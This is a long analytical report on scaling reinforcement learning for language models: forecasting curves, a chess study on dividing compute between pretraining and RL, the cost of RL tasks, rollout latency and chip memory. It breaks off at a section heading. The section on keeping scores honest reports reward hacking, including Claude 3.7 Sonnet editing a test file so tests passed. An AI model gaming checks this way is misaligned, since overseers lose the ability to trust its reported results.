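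Khatri and colleagues first compared training recipes on a model with 8 billion parameters, in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours, and combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL. They then reversed each choice in turn, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. The curve, fitted to the first half of each run, closely predicted the second half. Finally, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run and extended it to 100,000. The fitted curve had a ceiling of 0.645, and the run levelled off near 0.65, well within the margin of 0.02 that they had estimated from three repeated runs.

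The predicted ceiling depended heavily on the shape of the curve. A power law, which pretraining researchers usually fit, predicted a ceiling of 1.0, a perfect score, when fitted to the same first half of the long run. Leaving out more of the early data lowered that prediction to 0.74, which is still well off, while the S-curve's prediction hardly changed.

This is good evidence that a developer can forecast a run from its first half, but much weaker evidence about the next tenfold increase in compute. The long run tested the forecast over a doubling of compute, and a run on a larger model tested it over slightly less than a tripling, whereas Ord's rule covers a range of thousands of times. The forecasts are also for new problems from the same collection as the training set. In runs with small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stalled while the pass rate on those problems kept rising.

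Cheng and colleagues met the same difficulty when they fitted both the S-curve and a straight log-linear law to the first 200 steps of training. The two fits were often almost indistinguishable over those steps. They then continued training to 350 steps, nearly twice the compute. The model trained only on maths followed the straight line more closely, but the one trained on maths and code bent towards a ceiling and scored below the straight line's predictions. Forecasts held up well for maths and for the average across tests, and less well for coding and planning.

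They also showed mathematically that both laws approximate the same training process over a short range, so a straight line doesn't rule out a later ceiling. Meta reported such a line in April 2026 for its Muse Spark model, whose success rate on training problems rose log-linearly with the number of RL steps. Steady log-linear gains therefore aren't unique to OpenAI, but each step takes more compute as rollouts lengthen, and improvement on training problems is the easiest kind to get.

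### Agents that learn games from scratch

In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, published by Google DeepMind in October 2026, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues tested predictions over a wider range than anyone has managed with language models. They trained small neural networks from scratch to play two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. They used an algorithm called A2C, in which one part of the network chooses actions and another estimates how many points will follow.

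The average game score was hard to extrapolate, so the study used Elo ratings, which come from chess. Every pair of agents played the same set of levels, and whichever scored higher on a level won it. A 400-point lead in Elo corresponds to odds of ten to one, and the rating has no ceiling. It rose by 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax for each tenfold increase in compute, so an agent beat one with a tenth of the compute about four times out of five.

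Zheng and colleagues fitted these lines to runs of between 10^15 and 10^17 FLOP. At 10^18 FLOP, the predicted win rates were off by about 6%. At 10^19, a hundred times the largest run in the fit, the prediction was about 80 Elo points too high in both games, or 11% in win rate. They count this as a success, and the predictions are accurate enough for planning a large run. But there are signs of flattening in Craftax, where agents of the size that the law recommended gained only about 123 points from the last tenfold increase in compute, against a predicted 224. The gain in Starpilot was 210 points, against a predicted 241.

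Little of this transfers directly to language models. The largest run used about 1/600 as much compute as the lowest estimate for R1-Zero's RL, and there was no pretraining for RL to build on. Zheng and colleagues treat the language-model studies as work on a specific application, and they doubt that a single scaling law covers every RL environment. In Craftax, for example, a smaller network overtook a larger one for a while, probably because the agents had learned to enter a dungeon and stopped fighting enemies, and swapping one skill for another doesn't need a bigger network. Qwen and Gemma also got worse at some tasks while they practised maths, so a language model's overall returns could be just as uneven.

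### What moves the curve

These slopes and ceilings depend on the training recipe, and recipes keep changing. In the experiments by Khatri and colleagues, one small change, switching the calculations in the model's last layer to 32-bit precision, raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Some recipes can't use more compute beyond a certain point. Their starting recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than a tenth of the model's answers were hitting the length limit. Raising that limit from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed progress at first but led to a higher ceiling.

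A recipe that works well on one model can also fail on another. When Chen and colleagues applied ScaleRL to a very weak model with half a billion parameters, its score on one set of maths problems was 19%, down from 25% before any training. With their own method, which gives the model several worked solutions to each problem before RL and more attempts during it, the model scored 41%. They report an average improvement of 3.76 times over four maths tests, but that average relies on ratios between tiny scores, such as a rise from 0.29% to 1.26% on olympiad problems. On a test of general reasoning, the gain was within the margin of error.

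Better training methods make Ord's rule less reliable as a forecast, though they have not disproved it. o3's AIME results fell on the same line as o1's, even though OpenAI had presumably improved its methods between the two. Either those improvements did little for the score, or o3 needed them to stay on the line. If it needed them, RL compute alone would have raised the score even less than the rule implies.

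The base model may matter more than any detail of the RL recipe. Khatri and colleagues also ran ScaleRL on Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters. With a sixth of the RL compute, Scout outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model, so how much a given amount of RL compute improves a model depends heavily on its pretraining.

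## How to divide compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning

Since RL gets so much more out of a well-pretrained model, a developer at parity can't assume that its next chips belong in RL. Suppose a tenfold increase in RL compute would add g points to the model's score, and a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would add h points. The split is as good as it can be when the last unit of compute buys the same gain in either stage. If both curves are log-linear near the current point, that happens at

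best RL share = g / (g + h)

A developer should spend more compute on RL than on pretraining only if ten times more RL compute would improve the model more than ten times more pretraining compute. The less productive stage still gets some compute, because multiplying a small stage's compute adds little to the total.

Published estimates disagree on how much models gain from more compute at each stage. In September 2025 Epoch AI wrote that tripling post-training compute had become at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute, which would put the best RL share at 50% or more. Ord estimates that a million times more RL compute matches a hundred times more pretraining compute. A tenfold increase in pretraining would then be worth three times as much as one in RL, and the best RL share would be 25%. Epoch AI was describing the first jump from almost no reasoning training, while Ord's figure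 covers many further orders of magnitude. Neither estimate came from an experiment that varied both stages.

### Thirty-six chess runs

Such an experiment needs many base models and a separate RL run on each, which nobody can afford at frontier scale. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, did it with chess. They wrote each move as four tokens (the piece, its old square, its new square and a flag for special cases such as check), so their models needed a vocabulary of only 81 tokens. Training followed the same stages as for a reasoning model:

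1. In pretraining, models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters learned to predict the next token in human games from Lichess, a free chess site. The longest runs used about 52 billion tokens.
2. In fine-tuning, the models learned to reason in chess moves before answering. A pretrained model proposed several ways a position might continue, and the training text listed these lines one after another, followed by the best of them.
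3. In RL, the models attempted puzzles with a single correct solution, eight times each, and GRPO updated the weights. An attempt earned 1 if every move was right and 0 otherwise.

Shen and colleagues ran RL on base models of four sizes (20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters), each taken after several amounts of pretraining, for 36 combinations. They tested the resulting models on separate puzzles, mainly measuring how often a model solved a puzzle on its first attempt. They counted 10 FLOP per parameter for each rollout token instead of the usual 8, because their version of GRPO also runs the reference copy of the model over every rollout.

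### The joint law

Most of the runs were too short to reach a plateau, so Shen and colleagues could not fit the full S-curve that Khatri and colleagues had used for ScaleRL. They fitted a straight line to the part they could see, and then asked whether facts about the base model predicted the line's height and steepness. They did, and the resulting law is

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log10 C_RL − log10 C_ref)

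- R is the share of medium-difficulty puzzles the model solves on its first attempt.
- C_RL is the RL compute, in FLOP.
- C_ref is a fixed reference amount, 10^20 FLOP, at which the second term is zero.
- N is the number of parameters and T the number of pretraining tokens.
- L is the pretraining loss, the base model's average error in predicting the next token of games it has not seen.
- f(L) is the level, the score the model reaches with the reference amount of RL compute.
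- g(N, T) is the slope, the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute.

For the level, they fitted an exponential:

f(L) ≈ 0.03 + 130 × e^(−12.85 L)

At a loss of 0.50 this gives a score of 24%, and at 0.45 it gives 43%. A small reduction in loss therefore raises the score after RL a lot, and raises it more when the loss is already lower. The slope rises with the logarithm of both tokens and parameters, but more with tokens. Ten times more pretraining tokens adds about 1.7 points to the gain from every later tenfold increase in RL compute.

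Pretraining loss predicted the models' ranking almost perfectly after a lot of RL compute. The rank correlation between loss and score was 0.93 at 10^16 FLOP of RL and 0.99 at 10^20. Scores after fine-tuning but before RL followed the loss less closely. The slope was harder to predict. Its correlation with the logarithm of the token count was 0.84, and the relationship did not hold on the easiest puzzles because the strongest models were already near a perfect score.

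The law also did well on runs it had not been fitted to. When Shen and colleagues left out one run at a time and predicted it from model size and token count alone, the typical error was about two percentage points. A separate check used the 20-million-parameter models, whose runs were long enough to level off. Their estimated ceilings ranged from 12% to 47% and were higher for better-pretrained models, so more RL on a weak base model would not have closed the gap.

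### The best share in chess

For the 20-million-parameter model, the best RL share rose from 5% at small budgets to 32% at large ones. At small budgets, the model played too badly for RL to help much, and it gained more from further pretraining. At larger budgets, further pretraining improved such a small model less and less, so h fell and the best RL share rose.

A developer with a growing budget would normally build a bigger model too, which keeps pretraining productive for longer. To allow for this, Shen and colleagues used the law to score hypothetical recipes, covering 13 model sizes, total budgets from 10^17 to 10^21 FLOP and about 400 ways of splitting each budget. When model size could grow too, the best RL share rose more slowly, from about 20% where the 50-million-parameter model first became the best choice to about 28% for the 680-million-parameter model. A fairly wide range of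 shares gives almost the same score, so the upward trend is more certain than either percentage. The best share did not get near one half anywhere in the experiment.

These are shares of FLOP, but a developer is more likely to be short of chip time. The formula g / (g + h) holds for whichever resource is scarce, so the best RL share of chip time would also be around 20–28%. RL performs fewer operations per chip-hour than pretraining, so its share of FLOP would be smaller. If RL runs at half the speed of pretraining, 28% of chip time is about 16% of FLOP.

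The best split also depends on whether the developer needs the model to succeed on its first attempt or in at least one of many. RL reliably improved the first attempt, but for all except the smallest model it hardly changed the chance of solving a puzzle at least once in 16 attempts, and sometimes reduced it. Extra pretraining often raised that chance more. This is because of how RL changed the probabilities of individual moves. On easy puzzles, it mostly raised the probability of correct moves the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes promoted a correct move that the model had given less than a 5% chance, but it also strengthened wrong moves the model already preferred. In one hard puzzle, the base model gave a wrong move a probability of about 95%. After 750 steps of RL, the correct move was its first choice, but a different wrong move still had much of the probability.

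Shen and colleagues repeated the test in ordinary language, with a 1-billion-parameter model pretrained mostly on mathematical web pages. They saved 14 versions of it at points between 10 and 200 billion tokens of pretraining, fine-tuned each one, and then ran RL on 24,900 maths problems. Versions with lower pretraining loss again scored higher after RL, and the slope again rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the token count. Because they used only one model size, they couldn't separate the effect of size from that of data. They also didn't use the results to calculate a best RL share.

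### From 10^21 FLOP to the frontier

In the chess models, the best model size grows as roughly the 0.63 power of pretraining compute, so going from 50 to 680 million parameters takes about 60 times more compute. If the chess trend continued, with the RL share rising by another eight percentage points for every further 60-fold increase, the share would reach about half at the 5 × 10^26 FLOP of Grok 4, which is close to what xAI's launch chart showed.

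The agreement is probably very weak evidence for the law, because Grok 4 used about 500,000 times more compute than the largest budget in the study and the law is only a local linear fit. The loss also has a floor, which Shen and colleagues put at 0.412, so f(L) can't go above about 68%. The RL term has no such limit, although a score can't exceed 100%. Some of the tilt towards RL at large budgets may come from this choice of formula, but the measured runs of the 20-million-parameter model tilted the same way.

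The law's errors were also larger for the largest model. When Shen and colleagues left out each model size in turn, the typical error was under two points for the three smaller sizes and nearly five for the largest, even though the largest model was only about three times the size of the next largest.

Chess also differs from language in ways that would change the best split. A program can check every move exactly, and the model needs no knowledge of the world. Extra data also lowers the loss much faster in chess. In the standard formula for pretraining, the avoidable loss from limited data shrinks as a power of the number of tokens, with an exponent of 0.68 for the chess models and about 0.28 for language. If extra text helps a language model less than extra games help a chess model, h is lower and the best RL share could be higher. But nobody has measured g in a comparable way for a large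 language model, and Shen and colleagues warn against treating their numbers as predictions for one.

### OpenAI's perplexity figures

Frontier developers don't publish how they split compute, but in November 2026 OpenAI did publish how the quality of its base models had changed since GPT-3.5. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, used perplexity, which Taylor and McCoy's *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* calls the standard measure of how well a model predicts text. It is calculated from the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next in a test text. The average of −ln(p) over the text is the loss, or log-perplexity, and e raised to that power is the perplexity. A perplexity of 2 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

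| Base model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 2.3 |
| The OpenAI model that began to solve major open problems in mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Range where OpenAI expects further new abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 |

The test text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. On this test, the base models barely improved for almost three years. According to blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's reading of the chart, GPT-5.2 was little better than GPT-4, and the much larger GPT-4.5 scored about as well as GPT-5.5 did more than a year later. Improvement resumed with GPT-5.3 and became steep during 2026. Mowshowitz concluded that OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 had come almost entirely from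 post-training.

Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out, and notes that OpenAI concedes the test set is small. One possible source of distortion is the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, which OpenAI changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new one cuts the same code into fewer, longer tokens, each token is harder to predict, and the loss per token rises even if the model is equally good. With 10% fewer tokens, a model with a loss of 0.91 would score 1.01. The loss could therefore stay flat across the change even if the models improved. But the change came in 2024, so it can't explain a steep fall in 2026.

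Microsoft tested its own base model on OpenAI's test set with the same tokenizer, and the result was close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The test is therefore usable on models that OpenAI didn't train, although one more point doesn't help determine whether the earlier curve has the right shape. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested that companies with different tokenizers report the loss per byte of text instead.

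OpenAI lists a bigger omission. Writing out a chain of thought makes a model much more capable without lowering its perplexity, so most of what RL does doesn't show up on this chart. Pachocki still gives lower perplexity most of the credit for new abilities, and points to the run of mathematical results that began at about 0.76. Mowshowitz objects that everything was improving at the same time, so the timing can't show which improvement mattered. The chess experiment avoids this problem because it varied the base model while holding RL compute fixed, and lower loss led to much better results after RL. That makes Pachocki's view more plausible, but it doesn't show how much of OpenAI's progress in mathematics came from pretraining.

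The steep fall does show that OpenAI was improving its base models again at about the time when RL must have stopped being a small part of its runs. thezvi's *GPT-5.5* reports that OpenAI described that model, released in April 2026, as having a new base. A developer near its best split between pretraining and RL would behave like this, since it would have to scale up both together. But OpenAI attributes the fall mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and a better algorithm or cleaner data lowers perplexity without more compute. The chart therefore doesn't show whether pretraining's share of compute rose.

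### Replacing pretraining with RL

Reasoning training helps explain the flat years. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, it had cut the pretraining needed for a given performance about tenfold, and it took almost no compute while RL was 1% of a run. Developers could therefore improve their products without a better base model.

That saving was mostly a one-off. A developer can cut pretraining by 90% and still match its old model, but RL then takes up a tenth of the run, so using more of it for the next improvement adds noticeably to total compute. If the developer keeps adding RL to the same small base, its model ends up like the 20-million-parameter chess model, for which the best RL share is high because the base model has little left to gain.

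The saving may be smaller than it looks, because some of the pretraining compute went into a larger model instead. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* (December 2024) cites a SemiAnalysis report that Anthropic finished training Claude 3.5 Opus but, instead of releasing it, used it to write training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to help score Sonnet's answers. Epoch AI raises the same problem in general terms and leaves open whether the large model's compute should count towards the small one's.

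Pretraining was also disappointing at the time. The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5, but big leaps are unlikely* reports, citing The Information, that pretraining changes that worked on OpenAI's small models stopped working on larger ones, and that good web text was running short. The affected model became GPT-4.5. Josh You told Transformer he believed OpenAI considered it worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. If h was low in 2024 partly because the methods were immature, it could rise again as they improved, and the 2026 fall in perplexity suggests that it did.

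### Small models trained on extra data

Large models also cost more to use. At the end of 2024, Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for Claude 3 Opus, $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $4 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Developers therefore have a reason to pretrain a smaller model for longer than they would if training were the only cost.

The usual reference point is Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind study of how to get the lowest loss from a fixed amount of pretraining compute. Its rule of thumb is about 20 tokens per parameter. A model trained on more is called overtrained, meaning a bigger model trained on fewer tokens would have predicted text better for the same compute.

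On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Reiner Pope estimated that frontier models are pretrained on about 100 times as many tokens as the Chinchilla rule calls for. He assumed that the total cost of pretraining, RL and serving customers is lowest when the three cost about the same. A pretraining token takes more arithmetic, but RL and serving use chips less efficiently, so the three token counts should be roughly similar. He guessed that one model serves 50 million tokens a second for two months, or more than 200 trillion in all. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, had heard that a frontier model is pretrained on 150 trillion tokens, though he admitted the figure was poorly sourced. For a model with about 100 billion active parameters, also a guess, the Chinchilla rule would call for only 2 trillion.

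Pretraining a model with 100 billion active parameters on 150 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^25 FLOP. With the same compute, the Chinchilla rule would give a model with about 870 billion parameters, which would need almost nine times as much arithmetic to generate each token, both for customers and in RL rollouts.

The hundredfold figure is probably too high, because Pope counts active parameters, while the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter comes from models in which every parameter is active. DeepSeek-V3 was pretrained on 400 tokens per active parameter, 20 times the rule, but only 22 per parameter overall, which matches the rule almost exactly. Neither count is clearly right for a mixture-of-experts model.

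The chess results are evidence against the claim in the podcast's chapter title that RL causes the overtraining. The best recipes Shen and colleagues found used token counts close to the pretraining optimum for chess, with no consistent drift towards more data, even though RL improves faster in their law on models that have seen more tokens. Their budget included rollouts but not serving customers, so serving is the likelier reason for training small models on extra data, at least while RL's share of compute is no more than about a quarter. Roberts and colleagues (2026), whose work Shen and colleagues summarise, also found that overtraining can become the best use of compute once a model makes repeated attempts at each question.

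Pope's assumption of equal costs implies that RL and pretraining should get equal compute. He called it a heuristic and said that developers know more than he does about the returns to RL. It is exact for a sum such as x + 1/x but fails when one cost responds more strongly than the other, so applying it to RL and pretraining amounts to assuming that g equals h. The chess runs and Ord's estimate both suggest that h is larger, by a factor of about three to four. If that is true of frontier models, a developer that already splits compute equally is using too much RL, and developers would choose to stop growing RL compute faster than the rest of the run well before total compute forced them to. A company that can't improve its base model, as Cursor couldn't when it built on Kimi K2.5, has good reason to use a much larger share of RL.

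## What could stop the scale-up before compute does

RL growth may stall before developers run out of chips, because each rollout also needs a task worth attempting, enough time to finish, and enough chip memory to hold the work so far. In a 2025 forecast, Josh You listed a shortage of varied problems as one way RL could stall early.

### What a task costs

An RL environment is the software in which a model attempts tasks, and the program that scores the results. It can be a copy of a code repository with a failing test, or a clone of Airbnb in which the model must find the cheapest two-bedroom flat for certain dates. For an Epoch AI newsletter in January 2026, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups, newer AI companies and frontier labs. Several put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000, though a complex software engineering task can cost $20,000. The surrounding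 software is extra. A simple website clone costs about $20,000, and one interviewee put a faithful replica of Slack at around $300,000, though one replica can host many tasks. Exclusive use costs four to five times as much.

The compute a task uses costs about the same as the task. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, started from Grok 4's price of $15 per million output tokens. They expected a typical rollout to reach 500,000 tokens within a year, and assumed 64 rollouts per task in each training run and five runs per task:

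500,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 × 64 = $480 per run, or $2,400 over five runs

They argue that a lab that spends $2,400 of compute on a $100 task gets a poor training run for its money. Erdil was by then at Mechanize, which builds RL environments, so all three had an interest in labs paying more for tasks. They also attributed the figure of 64 rollouts to DeepSeek-R1, which used 16. Sixty-four may still be realistic, because some of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts.

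If half of Grok 4's estimated $490 million training cost went into RL, at $480 of compute per task, xAI would have needed about 500,000 tasks. It probably needed more, because a token costs xAI less than it charges customers. Buying 500,000 new tasks would cost between $100 million and $1 billion. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Barber and Denain consider that small compared with the $19 billion that OpenAI was projected to spend on R&D compute in 2026. But if final training runs take a tenth of that $19 billion, they cost about $2 billion, and spending $1 billion on environments would add about half as much again.

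Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, instead measured the need for training problems by how long a person would take to work through them. They estimated six years for DeepSeek-R1's problems and 6,000 to 10,000 years for RL on the scale of a frontier pretraining run, about as much work as went into the game *Grand Theft Auto V*. They relied on Erdil's old estimate of R1's compute, which was 20 to 100 times too high. With the corrected figure, and at most 333,000 questions for R1-Zero, the same method gives 60,000 to 300,000 years. More attempts at each problem would lower the total, as would a larger model, which uses more compute per token.

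Writing that many tasks by hand is impractical. Barnett and colleagues proposed "replication training", in which the model gets a detailed specification of an existing program and has to write one that behaves identically. There is plenty of software to copy and the scoring is objective, but writing thorough tests still takes engineers a lot of work. DeepSeek and Cursor have both started generating tasks automatically.

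The market is growing too. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026), an executive at the data supplier Scale AI said in February 2026 that RL made up more than half of the company's training work, up from probably less than a quarter six months before. *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026) reports that insiders from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have backed one environment start-up. Chinese developers also buy from American suppliers. Forbes estimated that the six largest spend about $500 million a year with US data-labelling firms, according to *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (EconoTimes, 2026), but Forbes had no separate figure for RL environments.

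Longer tasks also help absorb compute. Erdil and colleagues cite an Epoch AI finding that transcript length was growing about fivefold a year. Even so, developers would need 200 times more rollouts each year if RL compute kept growing at its 2025 rate. If its growth slowed to fourfold a year after RL caught up with pretraining, longer rollouts alone would absorb the added compute. The shortage of tasks should therefore be worst before RL catches up and ease afterwards, though longer tasks also cost more to build.

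### Keeping the scores honest

Barber and Denain's interviewees worried less about finding experts than about managing them. One founder called maintaining quality while scaling "the number one bottleneck". A researcher complained that it is hard to tell whether contractors are having a language model write the tasks. Another said that most people who clone websites produce copies too buggy to use for training.

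Tasks also stop being useful as a model learns to solve them. Interviewees wanted a model to pass a new task at least 2–3% of the time, because GRPO has nothing to compare when every attempt fails. One suggested retiring a task once the pass rate reaches about 70%. A developer that does more RL therefore has to keep replacing its easier tasks with harder ones, which are more difficult to write and check.

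The quality that interviewees mentioned most was resistance to reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. On a bug-fixing task, for instance, the model might look up the solution online or read later versions of the repository that contain the fix. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, Dylan Patel and AJ (2025) describe how Claude 3.7 Sonnet edited the test file so that the tests passed.

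More compute makes this problem worse. If a model finds a flaw in the scoring once in 100,000 rollouts, it would do so about 50 times in R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts and about 5,000 times in a run with a hundred times as many. GRPO also reinforces a success most strongly when it is the only one among the attempts at a task, whether the model solved the task or cheated. Training then makes the cheat more common, and later rollouts waste compute on it.

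Developers have reduced reward hacking but not eliminated it. Dylan Patel and AJ credit Anthropic with reducing it significantly in Claude 4 through better environments, clearer rewards and monitoring. Barber and Denain report that models had improved over the year before their interviews, but that making a grader robust still took many rounds of fixes. These fixes make each usable task slower and more expensive to produce, which matters most to a developer trying to scale up quickly.

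### Tasks that a model can't repeat

Podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that a task must have a clear way to check the answer and also be "grindable", meaning that a developer can run many attempts in parallel, each from an identical starting point. In coding, a thousand agents can each get their own copy of the same repository. The developer can then see which differences between the attempts led to success.

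Patel's example is computer use, in which a model operates websites and applications as a person would. Success is usually easy to check, since the item was either ordered or not, but progress had been much slower than in coding and maths. He thinks this is partly because a developer can't send a thousand agents through the same Amazon checkout without Amazon detecting and blocking them. (Amazon has sued Perplexity over its shopping agent.) He also blames a shortage of good visual data in pretraining and the amount of context that video takes up, so the slow progress doesn't show how much repeatability alone matters.

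Developers can avoid this problem by cloning the websites, and Patel expects computer use to improve a lot once models can write faithful clones themselves. He sees no such fix for winning an election, arguing a court case or building a company. Nobody can replay those a thousand times, and the results may take years.

Labs can still apply RL to work with no single right answer by having another model grade it against a rubric. OpenAI recruited more than 260 physicians to write rubrics for health questions. *Reinforcement Learning without Verifiable Rewards* (Brown, 2026) also covers rubrics drawn from web searches, supervision from real code changes, and simulated tools. But a model grader can be exploited, as DeepSeek found, and its score measures only how good a plan looks, not whether the plan would have worked.

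Progress on unrepeatable tasks depends on transfer, the extent to which skills learned on repeatable tasks carry over to them. If transfer is strong enough, a lab doesn't need an environment for running a company. Dwarkesh Patel calls whether it is strong enough an open question, but he is doubtful. He points to Dario Amodei's remark that a model trained on short contexts may get worse when it has to work with long ones. Patel argues that if skills don't carry over from short tasks to long ones, they are unlikely to carry over from office tasks to building a business, though he admits he may be reading too much into the remark. Scale AI's Chetan Rane told Kantrowitz that there was proof of some generalisation, but also "fundamental limitations".

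In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel argues that weak transfer already raises developers' costs. Each skill, even polishing a Word document, takes hundreds of experts to write examples and rubrics. He adds that this may not matter much commercially, because developers can train directly on common office tasks and spread the cost over billions of uses.

### How many steps fit into three months

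Long tasks also limit the number of times a developer can update the model. A three-month run lasts about 2,160 hours, which allows about 4,300 steps if each step has to wait half an hour for its rollouts, but only 270 if each has to wait eight hours. R1-Zero's training took 10,400 steps of a little over a minute each. With eight-hour rollouts, the same number of steps would take nine and a half years.

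Adding chips doesn't make a single rollout much shorter, because a model writes each token after the one before. The extra chips do allow more rollouts per step, which makes each update more reliable. According to Dylan Patel and AJ, DeepSeek was serving customers at about 20 tokens a second in 2025. At that speed, a model takes half an hour to write 36,000 tokens and about seven hours to write 500,000, the length Erdil and colleagues projected. A developer can speed up rollouts by running fewer on each chip, but every token then takes more chip time. Agents also have to wait for their tools, which mostly run on separate servers.

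In synchronous training, the whole system waits for the slowest rollout before it updates the weights. In asynchronous training, generating chips start a new rollout as soon as they finish one, and training chips update the weights whenever enough rollouts have arrived. The drawback is that each rollout comes from an older version of the model than the one it is used to train. Policy lag is the number of updates between the two versions. With eight-hour rollouts and an update every hour, the lag is about eight, and a three-month run gets 2,160 updates, compared with 270 in synchronous training.

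Training can tolerate that much lag, at least on fairly small models. In *FlashREINFORCE* (2026), Hu, Zhang and colleagues at Nvidia kept a 1.5-billion-parameter model stable for 6,000 updates at a lag of four, and a 30-billion-parameter model stable for 1,450 updates at a lag of eight. GRPO is awkward for training with lag because it can't score any attempt at a question until the whole group of attempts has finished. Hu and colleagues instead used one rollout per question and compared its score with the batch average. They also limited how far each update could move the model, and kept long failed attempts from dominating the update. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses one rollout per question.

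The hardest problems tend to need the longest rollouts, so their data is usually the most out of date when it reaches the trainer. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) warns that rejecting the oldest data may throw away too many hard problems, and proposes a smaller penalty for time spent generating than for time spent waiting in the queue afterwards. Some systems start more rollouts than they need and drop the slowest, while others pause long rollouts at each update and resume them with the new weights. *DORA* (2026) instead keeps several versions of the model running, so that a long rollout can finish on the version that started it.

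For tasks that run inside a data centre, these methods have turned the time limit from a hard barrier into a loss of efficiency, but they can't speed up a laboratory experiment that takes weeks.

### Memory matters more than FLOP

Generation accounts for only 2 of the 8 FLOP per parameter that RL uses on each token, but it usually takes most of the chip time. If chips reach 5% of their peak speed in generation and 30% in training, generation takes 40 units of chip time (2 / 0.05) and training takes 20 (6 / 0.30). Memory is the bottleneck in generation, and agents use it especially heavily because they keep rereading their own history. On the model marketplace OpenRouter, cached prompts make up more than 85% of the tokens that agents use, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. A chip does hardly any arithmetic on cached text, but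 the text still takes up memory and bandwidth.

Epoch AI built an index that compares chips by how many agent requests they can serve at once. The index accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic speed (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* applies it to chip sales. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the capacity to run agents of all AI chips sold to date grew 4.6-fold, while their peak 8-bit compute grew only 2.6-fold. The difference came mostly from Nvidia's Blackwell chips. They provide 73% of the agent capacity but only half of the peak compute, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT.

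FLOP has therefore become a worse measure of RL effort. An estimate based on the number of chips, their peak speed and a fixed utilisation would have missed a 1.8-fold rise in the agent work those chips could do. Training on the rollouts doesn't speed up in the same way. In the example above, generation would fall from 40 units of chip time to about 23 while training stayed at 20, so the same peak compute would support about 1.4 times as much RL. The number of RL tokens therefore has some room to keep growing after convergence, even if RL's chip time doesn't.

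That room may not last. Epoch AI's index assumes that each request has 262,000 tokens of cached text and about 1,000 new ones, which fits agents' work much better than maths problems. iXBT reports that a GB300, one of the Blackwell chips, reached only about half its predicted throughput in a test with the Kimi K3 model. The gain from switching to Blackwell was also unusually large. By Epoch AI's estimate, a GB300 has eight times the agent capacity of the older H200, while the next step, to Nvidia's VR200, brings a 2.2-fold gain. The memory-maker Micron expects shortages to worsen in 2027 and 2028. Epoch AI thinks a compute crunch is likely near for the long-context work that agents do, so paying customers will want the same chips that RL uses.

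RL has an advantage over pretraining here because the chips generating rollouts don't all have to be in one place. At quiet times of day, a company can generate rollouts on the chips that serve its customers. Dylan Patel and AJ knew of at least one lab that was already using idle inference chips to produce synthetic training data.

### Which limit has slowed RL in practice

The supply of good tasks has probably slowed RL the most. One founder told Barber and Denain that the only thing holding back the company's revenue was the difficulty of producing more tasks at the required quality, so labs wanted more than they could get. DeepSeek credits better tasks and environments for nearly all of the improvement in V4.1-Flash, which also supports this. A big jump in RL compute did not put Grok 4 clearly ahead of its rivals, perhaps because xAI did not have enough good tasks to match. But diminishing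 returns to RL would look the same from outside, and xAI has not said how many tasks it used.

Even so, the shortage has not stopped the scale-up. xAI and Cursor both say they have reached parity. Prices don't suggest a severe shortage either. In August 2025 Erdil and colleagues predicted that labs would soon be paying a few thousand dollars per task, but five months later the usual price was still $2,000 or less.

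The evidence that time or hardware has slowed RL is weaker. In 2026, several research groups published ways to avoid waiting for long rollouts, which suggests that the wait was costing money, but no large developer has said that it made a run smaller. Poor utilisation has a clearer effect, because it makes convergence happen sooner.

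## What a slowdown in reinforcement-learning compute means for the pace of progress

Growth in RL compute has to slow eventually, whether chips, tasks or time run short first. AI progress would slow with it only if that growth was producing much of the improvement and nothing else could replace it.

### From 50 points a year to 10

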